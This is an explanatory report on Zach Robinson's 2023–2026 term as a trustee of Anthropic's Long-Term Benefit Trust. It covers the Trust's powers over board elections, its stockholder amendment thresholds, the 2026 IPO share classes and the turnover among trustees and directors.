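# Zach Robinson as a Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

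## Who is Zach Robinson, and how did he become a trustee?

Zachary (Zach) Robinson is chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, groups and an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. From 2023 until January 2026 he was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects a majority of the board of Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the AI model Claude. Anthropic named him as one of five initial trustees when it announced the Trust on 19 September 2023. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he and another founding trustee, Kanika Bahl, had concluded their terms.

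Trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors and advise the board and the company's leaders. They do not run the company or sit on its board. Most companies have no similar arrangement.

### Whom a board answers to

A corporation's board of directors selects and oversees the chief executive and other senior leaders, and answers to the stockholders. By default, as Anthropic described in its 2023 announcement, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for failing in their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations that come with the post. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Customers, employees and the general public have no equivalent rights. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour these groups at the stockholders' expense, but directors who want to keep their jobs have a reason to put stockholders first.

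Anthropic first departed from this arrangement by incorporating in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

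In 2023 Anthropic said Delaware law permits this balancing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the balancing as a requirement. The public cannot enforce that requirement, which limits the significance of the change. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Billy Perrigo of TIME in May 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its mission. He called the corporate form "a flexibility, not a mandate". The form does give directors some protection, since stockholders would find it harder to sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. But the stockholders of an ordinary public benefit corporation still elect the board. Even if directors acted lawfully in holding back a risky product, stockholders could replace them with directors who would release it.

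### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to somebody besides investors, and it based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on third parties who never agreed to it. The textbook example is pollution from a factory. Anthropic also cited financial risk from banks, security risks from weapons makers and, on the positive side, the benefits of education to people other than the student. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the costs they bear because they deal with a company directly, but the general public has no contract with the company through which to bargain.

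On this view, the larger a company's externalities, the less one should trust ordinary corporate governance to protect outsiders. Anthropic thought AI might have larger externalities than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption, and threats to humanity as a whole, as well as enormous benefits to health and safety. It added that the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries could not keep up with the pace of AI.

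Israel gave TIME an example of the problem. A company profits from having the best model on the market for as long as possible, but its safety researchers grow more confident in a finished model the longer they can test it before launch. Each extra week of testing loses the company a week of sales, and the people a dangerous model might hurt have no say in how long the company tests.

Anthropic argued that profit and public benefit mostly support each other, because safety research needs advanced models and advanced models need revenue. It therefore expected the Trust to stay out of daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy, and to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. For instance, the trustees might make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor got to market first.

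Daniel Colson, who runs a non-profit research group called the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to have done a good job on its structure. But he thought no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI, and that governments should do it through binding rules. Anthropic's own reasoning is compatible with this objection, because if the problem is that the law has not caught up, a trust inside one company is at best a partial substitute for law.

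### From committee to trust

The plan for the Trust is about as old as Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, started Anthropic in 2021. They decided to disregard venture capitalists' usual advice to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone. That same year, they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for Anthropic's Series A, an early round of investment.

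The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic reworked the legal design and looked for suitable members. Its outside lawyers included John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the firm Wilson Sonsini. Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors, also worked on the plan. The work included "red teaming", or deliberately attacking the design to find its weak points. When its Series C investment round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries its right to elect directors.

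In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained the Trust's unusual legal form. Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set one up. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which trustees run to pursue a stated aim that, in this case, mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

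Those involved called the arrangement an experiment. Feldman told TIME that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried anything exactly like it. Anthropic wrote that it was not yet ready to recommend the model to others, and it gave large supermajorities of stockholders the power to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

### The first five trustees

Anthropic said that it found the trustees through a year-long search and interview process. It was looking for people with thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits, likely course and effects on society. The five held these posts when it announced them:

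| Trustee | Post in September 2023 | What the organisation does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Works on access to health care in poorer countries |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | International development charity |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Research on AI safety |
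| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | Policy research, much of it on defence and security |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Charity that housed several effective altruism projects |

Accounts differ on who within Anthropic chose the first members of the trust, a body meant to be independent of the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its board chose them. Perrigo reported in TIME that the company's executives did. Morley and his co-authors wrote only that the company did, which fits either version. Both could be true, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, were also directors. The distinction has some importance because the trustees elect directors, and the directors oversee the executives. If the executives chose the trustees, they helped choose the people who would elect their own supervisors.

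That was a one-time arrangement. Sitting trustees choose all later trustees, which Morley and colleagues compared to how a non-profit hospital's directors appoint their successors. The trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but only the trustees vote.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers made the terms that short so that trustees would have to re-evaluate one another often. The company chose Robinson initially, but he served for more than two years, so his fellow trustees presumably renewed his term twice.

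The rules on money are meant to keep Anthropic's share price from influencing trustees' judgement. In 2023 Anthropic called the trustees "financially disinterested". When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in 2026, Anthropic wrote that trustees hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. It did not say how much they are paid. Robinson had left by then, but the statement agrees with what Anthropic told TIME about equity in 2024, while he was serving. Unlike a director who holds shares, a trustee does not grow richer as Anthropic grows, and so loses no money by voting for a cautious director.

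### Robinson's path to the role

Robinson began his career as a consultant at Bain and Company, then became director of product and strategy at a start-up, Ivy Research Council. He then joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds much of the effective altruism movement, and became its chief of staff. According to his official biography, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson*, he managed communications and grant-making teams there and wrote organisation-wide policies to help Open Philanthropy grow. He also looked for new causes for it to support within Global Health and Wellbeing. The biography does not mention any work on Open Philanthropy's separate programme on global catastrophic risks.

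His next job resulted from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022 because of fraud. The collapse harmed effective altruism, to which FTX's philanthropic arm had given large sums. Much of the harm was to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and other projects were legally parts of these charities, although outsiders tended to think of them as independent non-profits. The charities therefore had to deal with the financial and legal consequences.

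Neither charity had ever had a chief executive. Project leaders reported directly to the boards, which ended up managing daily operations after FTX collapsed. Two board members, Will MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, also had to stay out of discussions about FTX because of their ties to its philanthropy. On 30 January 2023, the boards made Robinson interim chief executive of the American charity, Effective Ventures US. *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author wrote for the boards, described the job as handling crises and helping the charities move to a better long-term structure.

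He still held this post when Anthropic named him a trustee eight months later, and he was not yet running the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures announced his appointment as the Centre's chief executive on 28 December 2023, in the Centre's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO* (2023), and he started in February 2024. He also kept his oversight of Effective Ventures US, as the head of the British charity explained that month in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. For nearly two years he led an important effective altruism organisation while serving as a trustee, which worried some people in the movement.

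### What he brought to the Trust

Anthropic said the trustees had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and listed the same four fields in its 2026 share filing. TIME's list of what the founders had looked for was the same except for public policy. Anthropic did not say which trustee represented which field or why it wanted Robinson, so what follows is inference.

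Some of the matches between trustees and areas of expertise are easy to guess. Christiano was the AI safety researcher. Matheny, as head of RAND, covered national security and public policy. Shah and Bahl ran large health and development charities, which is close to social enterprise. Robinson had until then worked in consulting, a start-up, grant-making and charity management, and by elimination he belongs with Shah and Bahl. None of the posts in his official biography is in AI, security or government. He may still have had the deep understanding of AI that Anthropic said it wanted, because a short list of jobs doesn't show everything he knew.

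His recent experience may have mattered more than his field. He had spent 2023 leading a charity with a complicated legal structure through a crisis, answering to a board and overseeing semi-independent projects. The Trust was new, its structure was untested, and its main formal power was to pick directors. A large part of that work is judging people and organisations, which does not require technical knowledge of AI.

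Professional connections may also have played a part. The search took a year and ended by September 2023, so it must have begun by about September 2022, when Robinson was still at Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked there, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, so at least one director was in a position to know Robinson's work. Anthropic has not said how Robinson's name came up or whether Muehlhauser had any role in the choice.

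Anthropic's own description of the trustees' role weakens the case for a generalist. The company expected its board to benefit from the trustees' "deep expertise and experience" in areas central to its mission, and its lawyers introduced the Trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Three of the first five trustees, Bahl, Shah and Robinson, came from posts outside AI. The mix was reasonable while Christiano and Matheny also served, but both men had left by the end of April 2024, and for a time the three generalists were the only trustees.

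## What power did the trustees hold over Anthropic?

The trustees' main power was to elect and remove some of the directors who oversaw the chief executive. If they disagreed with a decision, they could replace those directors but could not reverse the decision themselves.

### From Class T stock to the chief executive

The Trust gets its power over the board from its Class T stock. Most stock gives its owner a vote and a share of the profits, but Class T stock gives almost nothing except a vote. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that its financial claim was very small, and by October 2026 it had no economic rights at all. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not affect the Trust's power, because the certificate of incorporation, the company's main legal document, sets how many directors the class elects.

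The Trust at first had the right to fill one of five board seats, and from November 2024 a majority of them. For more than a year after Robinson became a trustee, therefore, the other directors could have outvoted any director the Trust elected. Anthropic said it phased the power in so that it could correct an experimental structure along the way. It also thought that a young company often works best with simple governance, while a company with large effects on society needs more checks.

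After that, the trustees could in principle have elected a board majority willing to delay a model or replace the chief executive. But they could not tell directors how to vote, because directors have legal duties to the company and must use their own judgement. If a director disappointed them, the trustees' only formal remedy was to remove that person and elect another.

Perrigo wrote in TIME in 2024 that the Trust would have limited influence because the directors it chose would face similar incentives to the rest of the board. An Anthropic employee later disputed this in an online discussion, writing that all directors have the same duties but those the Trust picks are likely to have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. That is a fair point, since a director with little stock loses less from a delayed launch than a founder does. But it also implies that Trust-elected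 directors may own some stock, which trustees are not allowed to do.

A majority of seats also did not guarantee control of every vote. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, earlier versions of the certificate required certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors. Three directors out of five make up only 60%, so three Trust-elected directors would have needed one more vote.

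Empty board seats can also weaken the Trust. In early October 2026, by loops' count, the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

### Information, notice and advice

Under an agreement with Anthropic, the trustees could request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues called this a broad power, but Anthropic could refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or when the cost and effort would clearly exceed the benefit to the Trust.

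Anthropic also had to notify the trustees before taking certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. From July 2024, these included any transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total voting power, which required five calendar days' notice. By October 2026, they also included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else.

The trustees' right to notice was weaker than a veto. Trustees who learned of a planned sale could ask the directors they had elected to stop it, and could replace directors who refused, though five days' notice left little time for that. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions, but the published accounts of the certificate support a narrower reading.

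The trustees also had an advisory role under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for deciding what safety measures its models need as they become more capable. In the policy's early form, Anthropic promised to share the results of its safety evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy and point out any deficiencies.

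By 2025, the trustees also received two kinds of report before Anthropic released a model. Capability Reports assess what dangerous things a model can do, and Safeguards Reports assess the protections against them. Anthropic consulted the Trust on changes to the policy, but the board approved them.

Trustees had no vote on whether to release a model. If Robinson had read a report and thought a model unsafe, he could have objected to the company's leaders and tried to persuade his fellow trustees and the directors. The trustees could then have replaced the directors they had the right to elect, but only by acting together, and the company might well have released the model before a new board could meet.

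The policy has since changed. *The Filing*, a 2026 online commentary on thesythesis.ai, says the Trust can request external review of Anthropic's risk reports. That would let trustees test the company's own account of its safety, which they could not do with only a right to receive reports. The commentary is a secondary source, and it appeared after Robinson had left, so he may never have had this power.

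### Who could hold the trustees to account

The trustees had obligations as well as powers. Most of the obligations came from the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic did not publish while Robinson served. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue a trustee, Delaware law lets the agreement name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

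Morley and colleagues presented this as a way to keep independent trustees accountable. It also means that only the company and its investors, from whom the trustees are supposed to be independent, can enforce the Trust's rules. Morley and colleagues mentioned nobody who could enforce them on behalf of the public.

### How stockholders could change the Trust

Anthropic wanted the Trust to be hard to dismantle but possible to fix, so its lawyers allowed for changes in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change at any time. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which it did about fourteen months before Robinson left. A supermajority of stockholders could make changes alone under the failsafe provisions.

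Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, criticized the failsafe provisions there in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He worried that the Trust would have little independence if stockholders could abolish it whenever they disliked its decisions. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority was required, and he thought a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough stock to reach it. They might never need to use the power, because the threat alone could make trustees cautious.

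Stein-Perlman also saw little reason for Anthropic to withhold the percentages unless they would make the Trust look weak. He complained that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any real power. He did not argue that it should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or abused its position.

He then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in the certificate in two ways, and both became harder a year after the Trust gained its right to a majority. The preferred stock in the table is the kind investors receive in funding rounds.

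| Type of vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes by each group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of general voting power, excluding Class T stock | 85% of general voting power, excluding Class T stock |

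Unless Anthropic amended these figures in the meantime, Robinson served under the lower thresholds for all but about his last two months. Under those thresholds, the founders, together with the holders of just over half of each of the two groups of preferred stock, could have approved a change.

But stockholders could not amend the certificate alone. At least 75% of the directors also had to agree, which meant four on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, an amendment would need the support of at least two of those three. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust well against changes to the certificate. He was less sure about changes to the Trust Agreement, which might have different rules.

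Anthropic's staff answered some of Stein-Perlman's other concerns. Israel, the general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google did not own voting shares, so they could not elect directors or count towards a supermajority. The Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, was also non-voting. This meant that the investors he had been most worried about had no vote, but it was still unclear who did. The employee who later disputed TIME's account called the amendments needed to override the Trust "extremely difficult".

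Stein-Perlman softened some of his criticism in the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. After trying to work out who owned which shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He had also feared that stockholders could use their right to enforce the Trust as a way to control it. Somebody independent of Anthropic had since told him that this right was normal in Delaware and applied only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let a trusted outsider read it and report any serious problems.

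The certificate thus answered much, but not all, of his original argument. In the version in force in early October 2026, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the Trust Agreement. Morley and his co-authors had written in 2023 that the same amendment rules applied to both the certificate and the Trust Agreement. Anthropic amended the certificate between the two accounts, so both may have been correct when written.

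The certificate also refers to a Voting Agreement, and loops understood the Trust to be a party to it. Such an agreement could require the trustees to elect directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it does, but Anthropic had not published the agreement. On 22 October 2026, nine months after Robinson left, Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

### What changed with the 2026 share offering

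Anthropic began to rearrange its voting rights for a public offering about eight months after Robinson left. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking stockholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares.

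The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | None |
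| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

As Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three. The founders' Class F share does not reduce the number the Trust elects. The Trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026, the month after Robinson left, although one of the four requires additional approval.

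The larger change is to the other three seats. Before the offering, holders of common stock elected two of these directors and investors with voting preferred stock elected one. Now the founders can fill all three alone if they agree. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Outside investors have lost the seat they controlled, which leaves the Trust as the only body besides the founders with secure control of any board seats.

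Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because of the Trust's power over its board, Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL. The term usually suggests a dominant founder or parent company. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance, and Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees must give this committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei learns in advance who will help elect most of the board.

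### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

The founders cannot use the general vote to undo the trustees' election of a director. Anthropic stated in its S-1 registration filing that the founders' 50.1% applies to the election of directors "other than the Class T directors", and that employees' Class E stock votes only on limited matters. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, but this cannot refer to the Trust's ordinary power over directors.

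His reading makes more sense as a claim about changing the Trust itself. The Class F share gives the founders a bare majority of the general vote. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, which by a rough calculation brings their share of the vote to near 60%. That would fall well short of the 75% or 85% required by the old certificate. If Anthropic kept a similar threshold, the founders would need other votes, most obviously from employees with special voting stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

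This is an inference about how the rule might work. Mowshowitz gave no voting threshold when he listed his main conclusions, and the founders would have much more power if they needed only half of the employees' votes than if they needed nearly all of them. If he is right, insiders now hold more of the power to override the Trust. Under the old class-by-class vote, the founders needed the support of investors, who might object to a trust that put safety ahead of profit. Employees may be more sympathetic to the mission, but many also own stock and work for the executives whom the Trust's directors oversee.

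The balance would change again if the founders left. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, whereas Lichtenberg reported that the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Public stockholders would then decide the general vote, but the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow outsiders trying to replace directors. Mowshowitz expected the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, although it would still have to act through the directors it elects.

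## What did the Trust do during Robinson's term and after it?

The Trust elected two directors while Robinson was a trustee: Jay Kreps in May 2024 and Reed Hastings in May 2025. From November 2024 it had the right to fill three seats. In April 2026, three months after Robinson left, Anthropic first announced that Trust-appointed directors were a majority of the board.

### The timetable and the first two directors

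Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, tied increases in the Trust's board seats to time and funding milestones without specifying them. Outsiders knew that the Trust was to elect a majority of the board by 2027, but could not tell whether it was on schedule before then. In May 2024, TIME reported that the Trust elected one of five directors and would elect two from July and three from November. Stein-Perlman, who had been pressing Anthropic for the milestones, called this encouraging and said he no longer needed to see them.

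| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it is known to have chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 to January 2026 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Hastings |

Kreps was co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, which makes software for handling streams of data. When Anthropic announced he had joined, it also said Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The board therefore still had four members and an empty fifth seat. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, filled that seat a year later.

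Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees when Anthropic announced Kreps and Hastings as directors, so Robinson had more influence over the choices than he would have had on a full Trust of five. However, the trustees may have begun considering Kreps before Christiano left in April 2024. They have not published their votes or said who proposed either man. In January 2026, Shah told Anthropic that Bahl and Robinson had helped appoint the two directors, and that Kreps and Hastings had strengthened the company's governance.

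Once Hastings joined, all five board seats were full. The Trust had the right to choose three directors but had chosen only two, so one of the others must have held a seat that the Trust controlled. In a later comment under AI Lab Watch's 2024 post, Stein-Perlman said he believed it was Daniela Amodei. By his account, common stockholders originally controlled her seat, the Trust took it over in November 2024, and the trustees never replaced her. He did not recall a clean source for this, but it is consistent with the number of seats. If he is right, the trustees could have replaced her, a founder, with a third outsider during Robinson's last fourteen months as a trustee, but did not.

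### Complaints about empty seats and missing expertise

One commenter under the AI Lab Watch post suspected that the Trust had missed its schedule and that Anthropic had timed the announcement of Kreps's appointment to head off bad publicity. Another thought the timing was a coincidence or the result of questions inside the company. Neither had evidence from inside the Trust.

Stein-Perlman was more worried about who the Trust was choosing. By the end of May 2024, nobody had replaced Christiano and Matheny, the two trustees he regarded as AI safety experts, and the Trust was appointing people from outside AI safety to the board. He called the combination "maybe quite concerning" and was disappointed that Anthropic had not disclosed Matheny's departure sooner.

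The choice of business executives also puzzled a commenter on the forum LessWrong. Under a post in *Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Shortform*, the commenter asked why anyone would appoint a chief executive, apparently Hastings, who presumably did not care about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Somebody replied that such a director might look safer to investors than a group of effective altruists would. This was a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed its chief executive and then took him back within days. The reply was a guess about motives, and the trustees have never given this reason.

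The most detailed exchange came in another online discussion in about autumn 2025, while Robinson was still a trustee. A critic argued that the Trust's directors were unlikely to oversee Anthropic seriously because they lacked expertise in AI safety and would not be working on it full time. He blamed the trustees, who he thought should treat governing Anthropic as their main job. Robinson and the other three trustees all ran other organisations. The critic wanted at least some of them to work full time for the Trust, with their own staff. He also proposed that a safety researcher report directly to the Trust, preferably as its employee, so that Anthropic could not fire the researcher.

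An Anthropic employee replied that the Trust had no deadline for using its rights and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. By then, all five board seats and four of the five places on the Trust were full. The employee added that critics often did not understand how boards normally work. Another participant, a former management consultant, thought the number of filled seats was a poor measure of a board. A good candidate might need time to sell shares in a competitor, for example, or to wait out a restriction after leaving government.

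The critic conceded that there was no fixed deadline, but pointed out that the delays had lasted much longer than a few months. The Trust had only three members for more than a year. He also doubted that a normal board would be good enough for a company building AI that might transform society. The employee answered the complaint about empty seats reasonably well, but did not explain why neither the board nor the Trust had an outside expert in AI safety.

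### The trustees who left and joined

Matheny left the Trust in December 2023, three months after Anthropic named him a trustee. He wanted to prevent any potential conflict of interest with policy initiatives at RAND, which he led. Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Anthropic said the remaining trustees would elect replacements "in due course".

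Richard Fontaine became the first new trustee in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and has worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah said his experience would help guide the company as increasingly powerful AI affected global security. Fontaine restored some of the security expertise the Trust had lost when Matheny left eighteen months earlier, but not the expertise in technical safety research it had lost when Christiano left.

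On 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced that Robinson and Bahl had "concluded their terms" and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Trust. It gave no other reason for the two departures. Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was at the time president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute. He had also helped lead a California state working group on advanced AI models. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing economies, security and the balance of power between nations.

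Two trustees left and one joined, which reduced the Trust from four members to three. Shah was the only one left of the original five. Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, bringing the Trust back to four. He had led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic wanted his advice on how AI was changing the economy and said he would contribute to its economic research.

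Cuéllar left the Trust after less than seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, leading its work on policy and its relations with governments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reported the appointment on 4 August. Anthropic said that the trustees would choose his successor in the usual way.

Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules meant to keep trustees independent. Trustees cannot own Anthropic stock, but evidently they can leave to work for the company. A trustee who hopes to do so has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions, but a waiting period between the two roles would have reduced the concern.

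Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and astronomer at Harvard, became a trustee on 21 October 2026. He was part of a team that found the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shah cited Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific collaborations, and that Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence when it went against prevailing opinion.

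The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that Stubbs had recently left a post advising Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI. In that post he had helped its members get access to several leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. He remained on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

Stubbs filled one of two vacancies on the Trust, joining the other trustees, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. No later appointment appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

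### Did the Trust's directors become a majority?

The board grew from five seats to seven in 2026. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term, joined on 13 February. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April. Anthropic said that with his appointment, "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." Shah said the Trust had chosen Narasimhan because he had spent his career managing scientific breakthroughs responsibly.

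Anthropic did not list which directors it was counting. The Trust had clearly appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, because the company had said so for each of them. A majority of seven is four, so there had to be one more. Observers have suggested either Liddell or Daniela Amodei:

| Director in April 2026 | Who controls the seat, if Liddell is the fourth | Who controls the seat, if Daniela Amodei is the fourth |
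| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Trust | Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Stockholders | Trust |
| Dario Amodei | Stockholders | Stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Stockholders | Stockholders |

The argument for Liddell comes from loops, who took both Amodeis to hold the two seats elected by common stockholders and Razavi to hold the investors' seat, which left Liddell for the Trust. But Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust, while its announcements of the other three did. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, also inferred at first that Liddell was the fourth. He changed his mind after Stein-Perlman suggested Daniela Amodei, whose seat he believed the Trust had controlled since November 2024.

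Anthropic's wording fits Liddell somewhat better. If Daniela Amodei counted as Trust-appointed, the Trust already had three of the five directors when Hastings joined in 2025, and announcing a new majority a year later would be odd. Both accounts of her seat may be right, for different periods. When the board grew to seven, stockholders other than the Trust gained a third seat, so she could have moved to it and left her old one for Liddell. This is an inference, and Anthropic's published statements do not settle the question.

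How independent the majority was depends on who the fourth director was. If it was Liddell, the Trust had put four people from outside the company on the board. If it was Daniela Amodei, the majority depended on a founder who was also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The trustees could have removed her, but she would have been unlikely to vote against management.

Either way, the majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, after two years on the board. loops presumed he had a conflict of interest, but this is not confirmed. His departure left the board evenly split, and as of 7 October the Trust had not replaced him. It is unclear whether it filled the seat before the share offering in November.

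In its share filing of 26 October, Anthropic stated that the Trust's directors would be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a phrase that includes empty seats. Even if the Trust chose Liddell, its choices were a majority of the sitting directors only from 14 April to 22 May 2026, unless it has since filled Kreps's seat.

### From safety researchers to public figures

None of the four trustees in late 2026 had made a career in AI safety research. Shah came from global health, Fontaine from national security, Bernanke from economics and Stubbs from physics. Yet Anthropic's share filing listed AI safety first among the fields trustees were meant to have expertise in. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

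Kingston made a similar point before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the risk of people losing control of AI. He acknowledged that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but not that he has the technical knowledge to judge Anthropic's efforts to prevent it.

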